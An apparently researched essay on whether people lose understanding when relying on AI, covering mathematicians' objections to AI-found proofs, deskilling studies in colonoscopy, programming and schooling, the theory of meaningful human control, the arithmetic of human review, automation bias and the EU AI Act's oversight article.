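Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6 and 6. He found that the differences of *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. When he later met difference sequences in class, he understood them much better because of this work. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that. A problem that someone else has solved can evidently still teach a child a lot. It is less clear whether professionals would spend years on one, and Gowers has worried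 about a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who understand it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the letter will age badly. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of proof have always changed, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted arguments. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully understand, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. These precedents only partly support his case, because different specialists could explain different parts of the classification, while nobody may be able to explain parts of Alpöge's proof. Nguyen also points out that navigators once admired the skill of finding longitude and that nobody mourns it now that satellites do the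 job. This comparison doesn't help him much, because navigators found longitude in order to know where they were, whereas he accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding.

Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians for the metric. Universities have counted papers and citations for decades, and he finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His criticism seems fair, but it also supports the medallists' diagnosis, since it means the proxy was misleading people before AI made it easy to satisfy.

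Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can lead a visitor to any answer and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled, and would immediately ask about the Riemann hypothesis and then work until they understood the answer. His optimism depends on the guides. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, so at least some of what is available now lacks a good explanation. That could change quickly, because a later system could still explain a correct proof well.

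### Credit and commercial conduct

The medallists also object to rushed announcements and missing citations, and much of the anger in September was about OpenAI's behaviour. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge for nearly a year on closely related equations. He says OpenAI began its effort only after it received information about their work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before the pair released it. But it accepts that its models may have benefited from records of how the two mathematicians used its products, with identifying details removed.

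None of this bears on whether understanding matters. A clear proof could still rest on someone else's unpublished ideas, and a company could properly credit everyone for a proof that nobody can follow. Alpöge, who was on the other side of the dispute with OpenAI, openly described what Claude had contributed to his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet he couldn't fully explain the argument he published. Secrecy is a partial exception, because outsiders can't understand the Yang–Mills paper until they are allowed to read it.

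### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to keep track of which results people understand. They call a finding verified when someone has checked its correctness by methods that the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. A verified finding is also understood if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

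- Authors who report a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Anyone whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions give credit for it.
- That work goes first to findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

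The Riemann hypothesis would be near the front of the queue. Many published results assume it, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes. Under the second rule, mathematicians who now treat those results as proved would have to say that the results rest on a proof nobody can yet explain. The October withdrawals show why such a record is useful, since one wrong sign forced the withdrawal of three manuscripts.

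A yes-or-no label would often be too crude. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so experts can partly explain why it works without understanding all of it. Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as a matter of degree, and a more useful label would name the parts that people can explain. They also concede that AI companies aren't bound by the norms of the scientific community. If a company keeps releasing results faster than anyone can examine them, the share that people understand will fall, however carefully mathematicians label their own papers.

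### Claim 3 inside and outside mathematics

Mathematics supports claim 3 because a correctly proved theorem stays true, so understanding is much less necessary as a safeguard than it is in a hospital. Thousands of mathematicians still think something is missing when nobody understands the proof. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* raises the possibility that they are protecting their own interests, and some probably are. But Thurston said much the same in 1994, when no machine threatened his job.

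Mathematicians seem to value understanding partly, but not only, because it leads to more theorems. Tao has said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics, which could then be used elsewhere. That reason would not apply in Litt's library, where every theorem already has a proof, but Litt still expects mathematicians to get to work. This is only a prediction about his colleagues, though a believable one.

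People in other fields may not lose as much. Many mathematicians take up their subject to understand it, whereas patients go to hospital to get well. Mathematicians can also wait for an explanation, while some patients would die if a hospital waited for one before using System A. Even physicists may not gain much from understanding the Yang–Mills proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory for its predictions. Tao would answer that engineers and physicists get their mathematics from textbooks, which people can write only once they understand the mathematics themselves. His answer is weaker if an AI can apply the theorem for engineers and physicists.

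In another respect, understanding matters more outside mathematics. No software can certify that a treatment will work on next year's patients, so understanding remains valuable there as insurance. Nor can anyone define good health formally enough for software to check. Engineering falls between mathematics and medicine. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, much as Lean checks a proof, but they can't prove that the specification covers everything the machine will encounter. If the specification for a lift omits what should happen in a fire, software that provably meets it may still be unsafe in one.

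## Whether relying on good answers makes people understand less

Claim 4 is that relying on answers that come without reasons reduces people's understanding, so doctors who used System A for twenty years would understand the illness less well than before. If their understanding didn't decline, claim 3 would give the hospital little reason to worry. Researchers have tested versions of claim 4 on doctors, programmers and schoolchildren, mostly since 2025, and their results conflict.

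The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A doctor's results while she uses A mostly reflect how good A is, while her results when A is switched off reflect her own skill and effort. Neither directly shows whether she understands the illness well enough to explain it or to spot a case that the usual treatment doesn't fit.

### How the loss is supposed to happen

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which discusses people who supervise automated industrial plants. Operators who once ran a plant by hand now watch a controller do it. Because the controller works well, they rarely intervene, and their skills fade. Yet they must take over when it fails, which is when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors had learned by running plants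 themselves, experience their successors would lack. She concluded that the most reliable systems might require the most spending on training, because people so rarely need to step in.

At the hospital, doctors would accept A's choices because those choices are usually better than their own. They would then stop working out treatments themselves and lose the practice. They would also get less feedback on their own judgement, because when a patient gets worse on a drug that A picked and the doctor only approved, she learns about A's judgement instead of hers. Trainees would not see anyone on the ward work out treatments. *Ontological deskilling* describes much the same sequence in existing accounts of medical AI, in which doctors lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation.

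### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

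The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. More than half of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as we would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed.

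With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was more than they found without it in the same months. It was less than they had found before they had the AI, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had made less careful. The hospital's own trial could have the same flaw if the doctors who treated patients by B's methods also used A on other days.

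In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure either. In their reply, they described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

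Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

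The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues infer that deskilling may be temporary. If they are right, the Polish doctors had probably stopped using an ability without losing it. That is only partly reassuring for a hospital that means to keep A for years. If A suddenly broke down, the hospital's doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, and some patients would need treatment before the doctors had readjusted.

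The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out lasting harm. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The first-phase rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.395, so the lower bound gives odds of 0.30, or a rate of about 23%. The data are therefore just compatible with a lasting fall of five percentage points, although the best estimate is a fall of one or two.

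The trial provides even less evidence about never-skilling, because it had no group of trainees who learned without AI. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first. If they would normally have improved in that time, a flat result could mean that they learned more slowly than usual. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre is more encouraging. According to a commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and weaker ones stayed about the same. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

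All three studies count growths that doctors found. None asked doctors to explain anything, so the studies bear on skill more than on understanding.

### Learning something new with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) came closer to testing understanding. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask a chatbot that could write the full solutions. All of them then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

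The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower than those without it on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on finding errors, probably because the group without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* presents this as a result about junior staff, but more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and experience evidently didn't protect them when the subject was new. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how long the gap would have lasted.

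Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot. Four programmers had it write all the code. They were the quickest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the chatbot write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the people who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions. But everyone who let the chatbot write the code could have asked it for the same explanations.

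*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments. In the first, people recruited online were given 12 fraction problems, and some could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning for three more problems. Those who had used it solved 57% of these, against 74% for the others. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the first 12, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying from the chatbot. The second experiment used a pretest instead, and among the 585 people analysed, the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%.

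Six points is therefore a better estimate of the harm than 17. That is still notable after a session of about 15 minutes, although it can hardly mean that people had forgotten fractions. They had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to try once they were used to getting answers, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. In the first experiment, the people who had lost the chatbot skipped more problems, but in the second the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The experiments measured performance without the tool, which depends on motivation as well as skill.

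How people used the chatbot again seemed to matter in the second experiment. Among those who had it, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that the choice caused the difference.

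A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoids this problem, because the researchers decided what kind of help students got. Some high school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4, and others used a version with safeguards to protect learning. Students with unrestricted access did better practice work, but then did worse on their own than students who had practised without AI. The safeguards prevented much of this harm. This study, too, measured performance without the tool. A student could do badly on such a test and still understand the topic, though that seems unlikely to explain the results of a whole group.

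Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. Liu and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online practice to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better. Both groups can produce the same work while AI is available, so an employer who sees only that work can't tell who could do it alone. The hospital would have the same difficulty with doctors whose patients all get A's choice.

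### People who learned from machines

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Students learned more from the tutor, as measured by tests soon after the lesson. The tutor took them through problems step by step, using solutions their teachers had prepared. Zhu and colleagues cite this result and Bastani's as evidence that the design of the help matters, but warn that neither shows AI to be good or bad for understanding in general.

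Even fixed hints can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics problems improved by 17%, and those who received no help improved by 1.85%. A comparison with no help is a weak test, but hints written by human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's.

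The board game Go provides a longer record. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used one such program to evaluate millions of professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After the superhuman programs appeared, the quality of play rose and players tried new moves more often, even though they had no program to help them during the games. Some of the improvement may come from memorisation, since a player who memorises the openings a program plays most will score well when another program is used to evaluate her moves, whether or not she understands them.

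Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach people chess ideas found only in a machine. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a chess program, for patterns that affected its play, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to another program. Four leading grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then attempted new positions. All four improved. Solving a new position is a better sign of understanding than repeating a move, but with four players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice alone. The grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words, so they had to work out the reasons themselves, using far more knowledge of chess than most people have.

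### Delegation, opacity and the metric

In most of these favourable cases, the learners still had work to do and soon found out whether they had done it well. Go professionals also had a strong reason to learn, since their careers depend on games they must play alone. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which made handing over the work a sensible choice. That limits how far the result applies to people who want to learn, though it may apply fairly well to workplaces where managers judge people by output.

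A metric can contribute to a loss of understanding by rewarding people for delegating. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But optimising doesn't have to have this effect. The two AI tutors in Bastani's study both used GPT-4, and one did much less harm because it was also built to help students learn.

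People seem to learn less when they take answers instead of working them out, whether or not reasons are available. This fits the evidence better than Claim 4, which attributes the problem to answers that come without reasons. The chatbots in these experiments would have explained any answer if asked, but people who simply took the answers still did worse. Go programs don't explain their moves in words, yet professionals improved by studying them.

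This revised claim applies to System B as well as to System A, because a doctor who approves B's choices without reading its reasons would lose practice and feedback in the same way. The revised claim therefore gives the hospital less reason to prefer B than the original did. B still has an advantage because its doctors could question its reasons, as the two programmers questioned the finished code, whereas A gives its doctors no reasons to question.

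They could still experiment with A, as Go players do with their programs. A doctor might enter an imaginary patient, change one blood result and see whether A changes the drug. A Go player who changes a position can play on from it and see who wins. The doctor can't treat an imaginary patient, so she would learn what A does but not whether it is right about the illness.

The simplest way to reduce the harm is for doctors to keep doing some of the work themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to track doctors' performance with and without it. With A, treating one patient in ten by B's methods instead would lead to about ten more deaths a year, on the earlier estimate. Alternatively, each doctor could write down her own choice before she sees A's, and then give the patient what A selects. This takes time but causes no extra deaths,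 provided that treatment can wait a few minutes. The doctor would keep practising her judgement but get less feedback, because she would find out when A disagreed with her but never what her own choice would have done.

Not every skill is worth this effort. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. Losing the skill did little harm because it was largely no longer needed. But nobody could be sure of that when the training changed, and a hospital that lets a skill go takes the risk that it will still be needed.

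### From people to fields

A field can keep its understanding of a subject even when some individuals lose theirs, because enough others may still understand it. But Heidari and Mohseni think over-reliance on AI erodes a community's skills and its ability to challenge claims more easily than its ability to explain them. A field could then keep teaching correct explanations after losing the people who could tell when one was wrong.

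The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that scientists might not notice such a loss because of three "illusions of understanding". Scientists who use AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do, much as people in Frank Keil's research overestimated how well they understood helicopters. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. And they may think the tools are objective, when the tools reflect their training data and their builders' choices. Scientists with these illusions won't try to recover the understanding they have lost.

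Messeri and Crockett reason from earlier research on human thinking and did not measure whether scientists who use AI have these illusions. The experiments on individuals give a little evidence against the first illusion. Shen and Tamkin's programmers rated their own learning lower if they had used AI, which suggests they knew they had missed something. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But people can worry about losing skills in general and still overestimate how well they understand a particular case.

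There is more direct evidence that research is narrowing. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of millions of scientific papers and found that researchers who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while AI-assisted work as a whole covers a somewhat smaller range of topics. A likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. But researchers in data-rich areas may simply have been the first to adopt AI, and the study can't easily separate the two explanations. A smaller range of topics means that fewer people are working in the areas where AI has least to offer, which are also the areas where a community would most need its own skills. It doesn't have to mean less understanding, since a field might come to understand fewer things better.

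*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies have records of huge numbers of users, but can't tell from them what those users have learned. Bainbridge's point about generations makes this evidence even harder to get. The Polish endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, nearly all of it without AI, so the effect she predicted would appear mainly in their successors, and most clearly once those successors' teachers had also trained with AI.

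## Meaningful control over decisions

A doctor at the hospital can reject any treatment that System A selects, and the board can switch A off. According to the first half of claim 5, people who don't understand A still lack meaningful control over its decisions. The idea of meaningful control comes from a dispute about weapons, in which people had to work out why someone who presses the button to fire a weapon might not be in control.

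### From weapons to a theory

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable, wrote a memo for diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2013 to discuss weapons that pick their own targets. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) pointed out that no state was likely to defend weapons without any human control, so the question was what counted as control. Its example was a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon can't fire unless she presses the button, but wiring the light directly to the trigger would have the same effect.

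The memo also described weapons that armies already had. A commander launches a sensor-fused shell over a chosen area, and the shell attacks the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a tank's engine. A tractor or a school bus might match it too. The commander doesn't pick the target, but if the area is small and the shell searches it only briefly, she can find out what else is there and hold fire if necessary.

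States still disagree about the term. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States denied that any existing rule of international law requires meaningful human control. Negotiators have since worked on a draft that refers to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and Article 36 (2025) counts predictability and explainability among its core elements. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

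### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing definition. They started from a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have made the car go right anyway. She is still responsible for the turn because she steered right herself. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, calls the control she has guidance control. She lacks regulative control, which requires real alternatives.

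For a person to have guidance control, the process behind their action must respond to reasons and be their own. A man with agoraphobia may see someone hurt in the street, know he should help, and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour doesn't respond to a strong reason he recognises. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it. Their tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with conditional statements from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a reason R that calls for an action X, and with everything else the same, tracking requires that:

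- if R held, the system would do X;
- if R did not hold, the system would not do X.

Getting the right results so far is therefore not enough. One of their examples is a program that has made no mistakes in telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It looks for snow in the background, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

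These conditions show why a stop button isn't enough. The board has regulative control because it could turn A off, but the button doesn't make A respond to a patient's reasons while A is on. Causal influence isn't enough either. The clerk who types in blood results affects A's choices, and the person at the fire button affects every shot. Legal responsibility can also exist without control, since a law could make the hospital's director liable for every death under A without giving her any way to prevent one.

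A system under meaningful control can still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons and she can answer for it, so both conditions for meaningful control hold. Ratti, who adapts the conditions to science, also treats control as a matter of degree. That seems right for the hospital, where A could respond to some of a patient's reasons but not others.

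### The two conditions at the hospital

Engineers can fairly easily test whether A tracks a reason that someone can state. They can take a real patient's record, add a refusal of blood transfusions, and see whether A's choice changes. They can do the same with thousands of records without knowing how A works. If A ignores the refusal, they can add a rule that blocks transfusions for anyone who has refused them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept solutions of this kind. They suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lanes.

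It is harder to decide whose reasons A should track when they conflict. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply tracking to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. They distinguish immediate reasons, such as a wish to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely. In a later example, Lucy takes over the steering and fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes back control, because safety is the more distant reason. By the same rule, A could overrule a doctor who wanted to use a favourite drug that would harm the patient. This could still be called human control, odd as that sounds, because the human reasons that matter here are mostly the patient's.

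Sometimes the reasons don't settle which option to choose. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) mentions a choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. Perhaps neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either. If so, A can't be following the balance of reasons when it selects the operation, because that balance favours neither option. The hospital could have A present both options in such cases and let the patient choose.

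Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Suppose A's engineers know that A is unreliable for patients with two particular illnesses at once, but assume that doctors will catch those cases. The doctors accept responsibility for treatment, but think A handles such patients well. Nobody understands both the system and the doctors' role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. The hospital could close this gap by telling the doctors which patients A handles badly, without having to explain how A works.

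### How much a person has to understand

Kozlovski observes that the theory deliberately leaves open what it means to understand a system's capabilities. It might be enough to know how the system usually behaves, or the person might need to know its inner logic. Most drivers know little about engines but control their cars well, because they know what will happen when they brake or turn the wheel. In *Human control and autonomous weapons*, Article 36 similarly calls for users to have accurate information about the outcome they want, what the technology does and where they are using it, as well as a chance to intervene in time.

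A doctor using A is less like a driver than a passenger in a self-driving taxi, who may know from experience that it will get her home but can't tell whether a sudden turn is a mistake. A driver doesn't need anyone to explain why the car turned left, because she turned it. The doctor does need an explanation, because A chose the drug. A driver also sees immediately whether the car is going where she wants, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient recovers, and never sees what another drug would have done.

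Suppose the doctors had a complete list of what A would choose for every possible patient. They would know exactly what A does but nothing about why. If the hospital described patients by 20 yes-or-no facts, the list would have 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. Software could quickly check whether A ever selects a transfusion for someone who has refused one. So when people can state precisely in advance which reasons A must respect, knowing what A will do can replace knowing why.

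But software couldn't check whether a choice was medically sensible unless somebody had defined "medically sensible". A doctor who read the list at one entry a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly 2,200 working days to finish. If she knew that A was avoiding a certain drug because the patients' kidneys were failing, she could assess thousands of entries at once. Knowing A's reasons would also help with patients whose important feature wasn't among the 20 facts.

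Kozlovski discusses a case from earlier work by Kevin Baum and others, in which a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, because accredited software recommended rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. He can say why he followed the recommendation, but not why the software made it, so he can't properly answer for the rejection. Baum and his co-authors conclude that such software should give reasons, as a human adviser would. Santoni de Sio has argued that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient to close gaps in responsibility.

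Herbert's case partly supports both views. His employer could have found the bias without explanations, by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's race and sex. Someone would then have known what the software did and could have stopped using it. But Herbert had to decide about April that day, and only a reason for her rejection would have let him see that this particular recommendation was wrong.

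*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that people with good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know a minimum about what the systems do. In one of its examples, security software flags a person as a threat, and a human reviewer sees from the video that the person is unarmed. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the software made the mistake, because the video shows that it did. The hospital's doctors usually have no evidence as decisive as the video, and when one of them disagrees with A about a drug, the doctor may well be wrong.

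### The arithmetic of review

Suppose another system reads scans and is right 95 times in 100. A reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct readings. Per 100 scans, she corrects 2.5 readings and spoils 3.8 on average, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%. This happens even though she is more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong reading as a right one, because there are 19 right readings for every wrong one.

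More generally, let *p* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The share of right answers after review is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*.

Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 19 in this example. If the system were right 80 times in 100, the ratio would only need to exceed 4, and the same reviewer would raise the number of correct decisions to 86.8. If the system were right 99 times in 100, she would lower it to about 95.5. If a hospital improves its software and keeps the same review procedure, a reviewer who used to raise accuracy can therefore start to lower it.

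Accuracy may be the wrong measure if some mistakes are worse than others. In the original example, review does more good than harm if the average error the reviewer corrects is more than 1.52 times as harmful as the average error she introduces. The hospital could also show her only the scans the system is unsure about. If there were 20 of these and they included four of the system's five errors, she would correct two errors and introduce 0.64, and the result would rise to about 96.4. But she would never see the fifth error, because the system was confident about that reading.

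### What reviewers do

Researchers have found that reviewers often accept too many automated recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence or thinking the case through. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to point out, while those without it missed 3% of the same events.

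Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong advice from an AI, but it does not fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained to use AI. Half saw chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic scores averaged about 73%. The other half saw advice without those errors and averaged about 85%.

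Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight of a different kind of error, discrimination, for the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is often visible only across many cases, so people who review one decision at a time are poorly placed to detect it. Each participant saw only a few recommendations, so the result may reflect the task more than their vigilance.

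Review can also fail because correcting an error takes work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions about images. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged than when they only had to flag them. A busy doctor who has to write a justification each time she rejects A's choice has a similar incentive to accept it.

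Other reviewers intervene too much, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. A manager can't fix both problems by telling staff how much to trust the system, because more trust leads to fewer wrong overrides but more missed errors. Reviewers can reduce both only by getting better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones, which a few of those judges could apparently do.

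*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For example, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

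These results agree with the arithmetic of review. They also pose some difficulty for claim 5, because people and AI together did not perform clearly better in the experiments that showed people the AI's explanations. But showing people an explanation may not make them understand. Most of the experiments were also short, and the latest dated from 2023. They measured accuracy, which can fall when a person exercises control and stay high when a person approves whatever the machine produces.

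Reviewing each case becomes even harder when a system takes many small steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied people who used its coding tool. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. This could mean that they had better control or were just more confident, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

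### Article 14 and its critics

European law makes human oversight compulsory for AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or medical devices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
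- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

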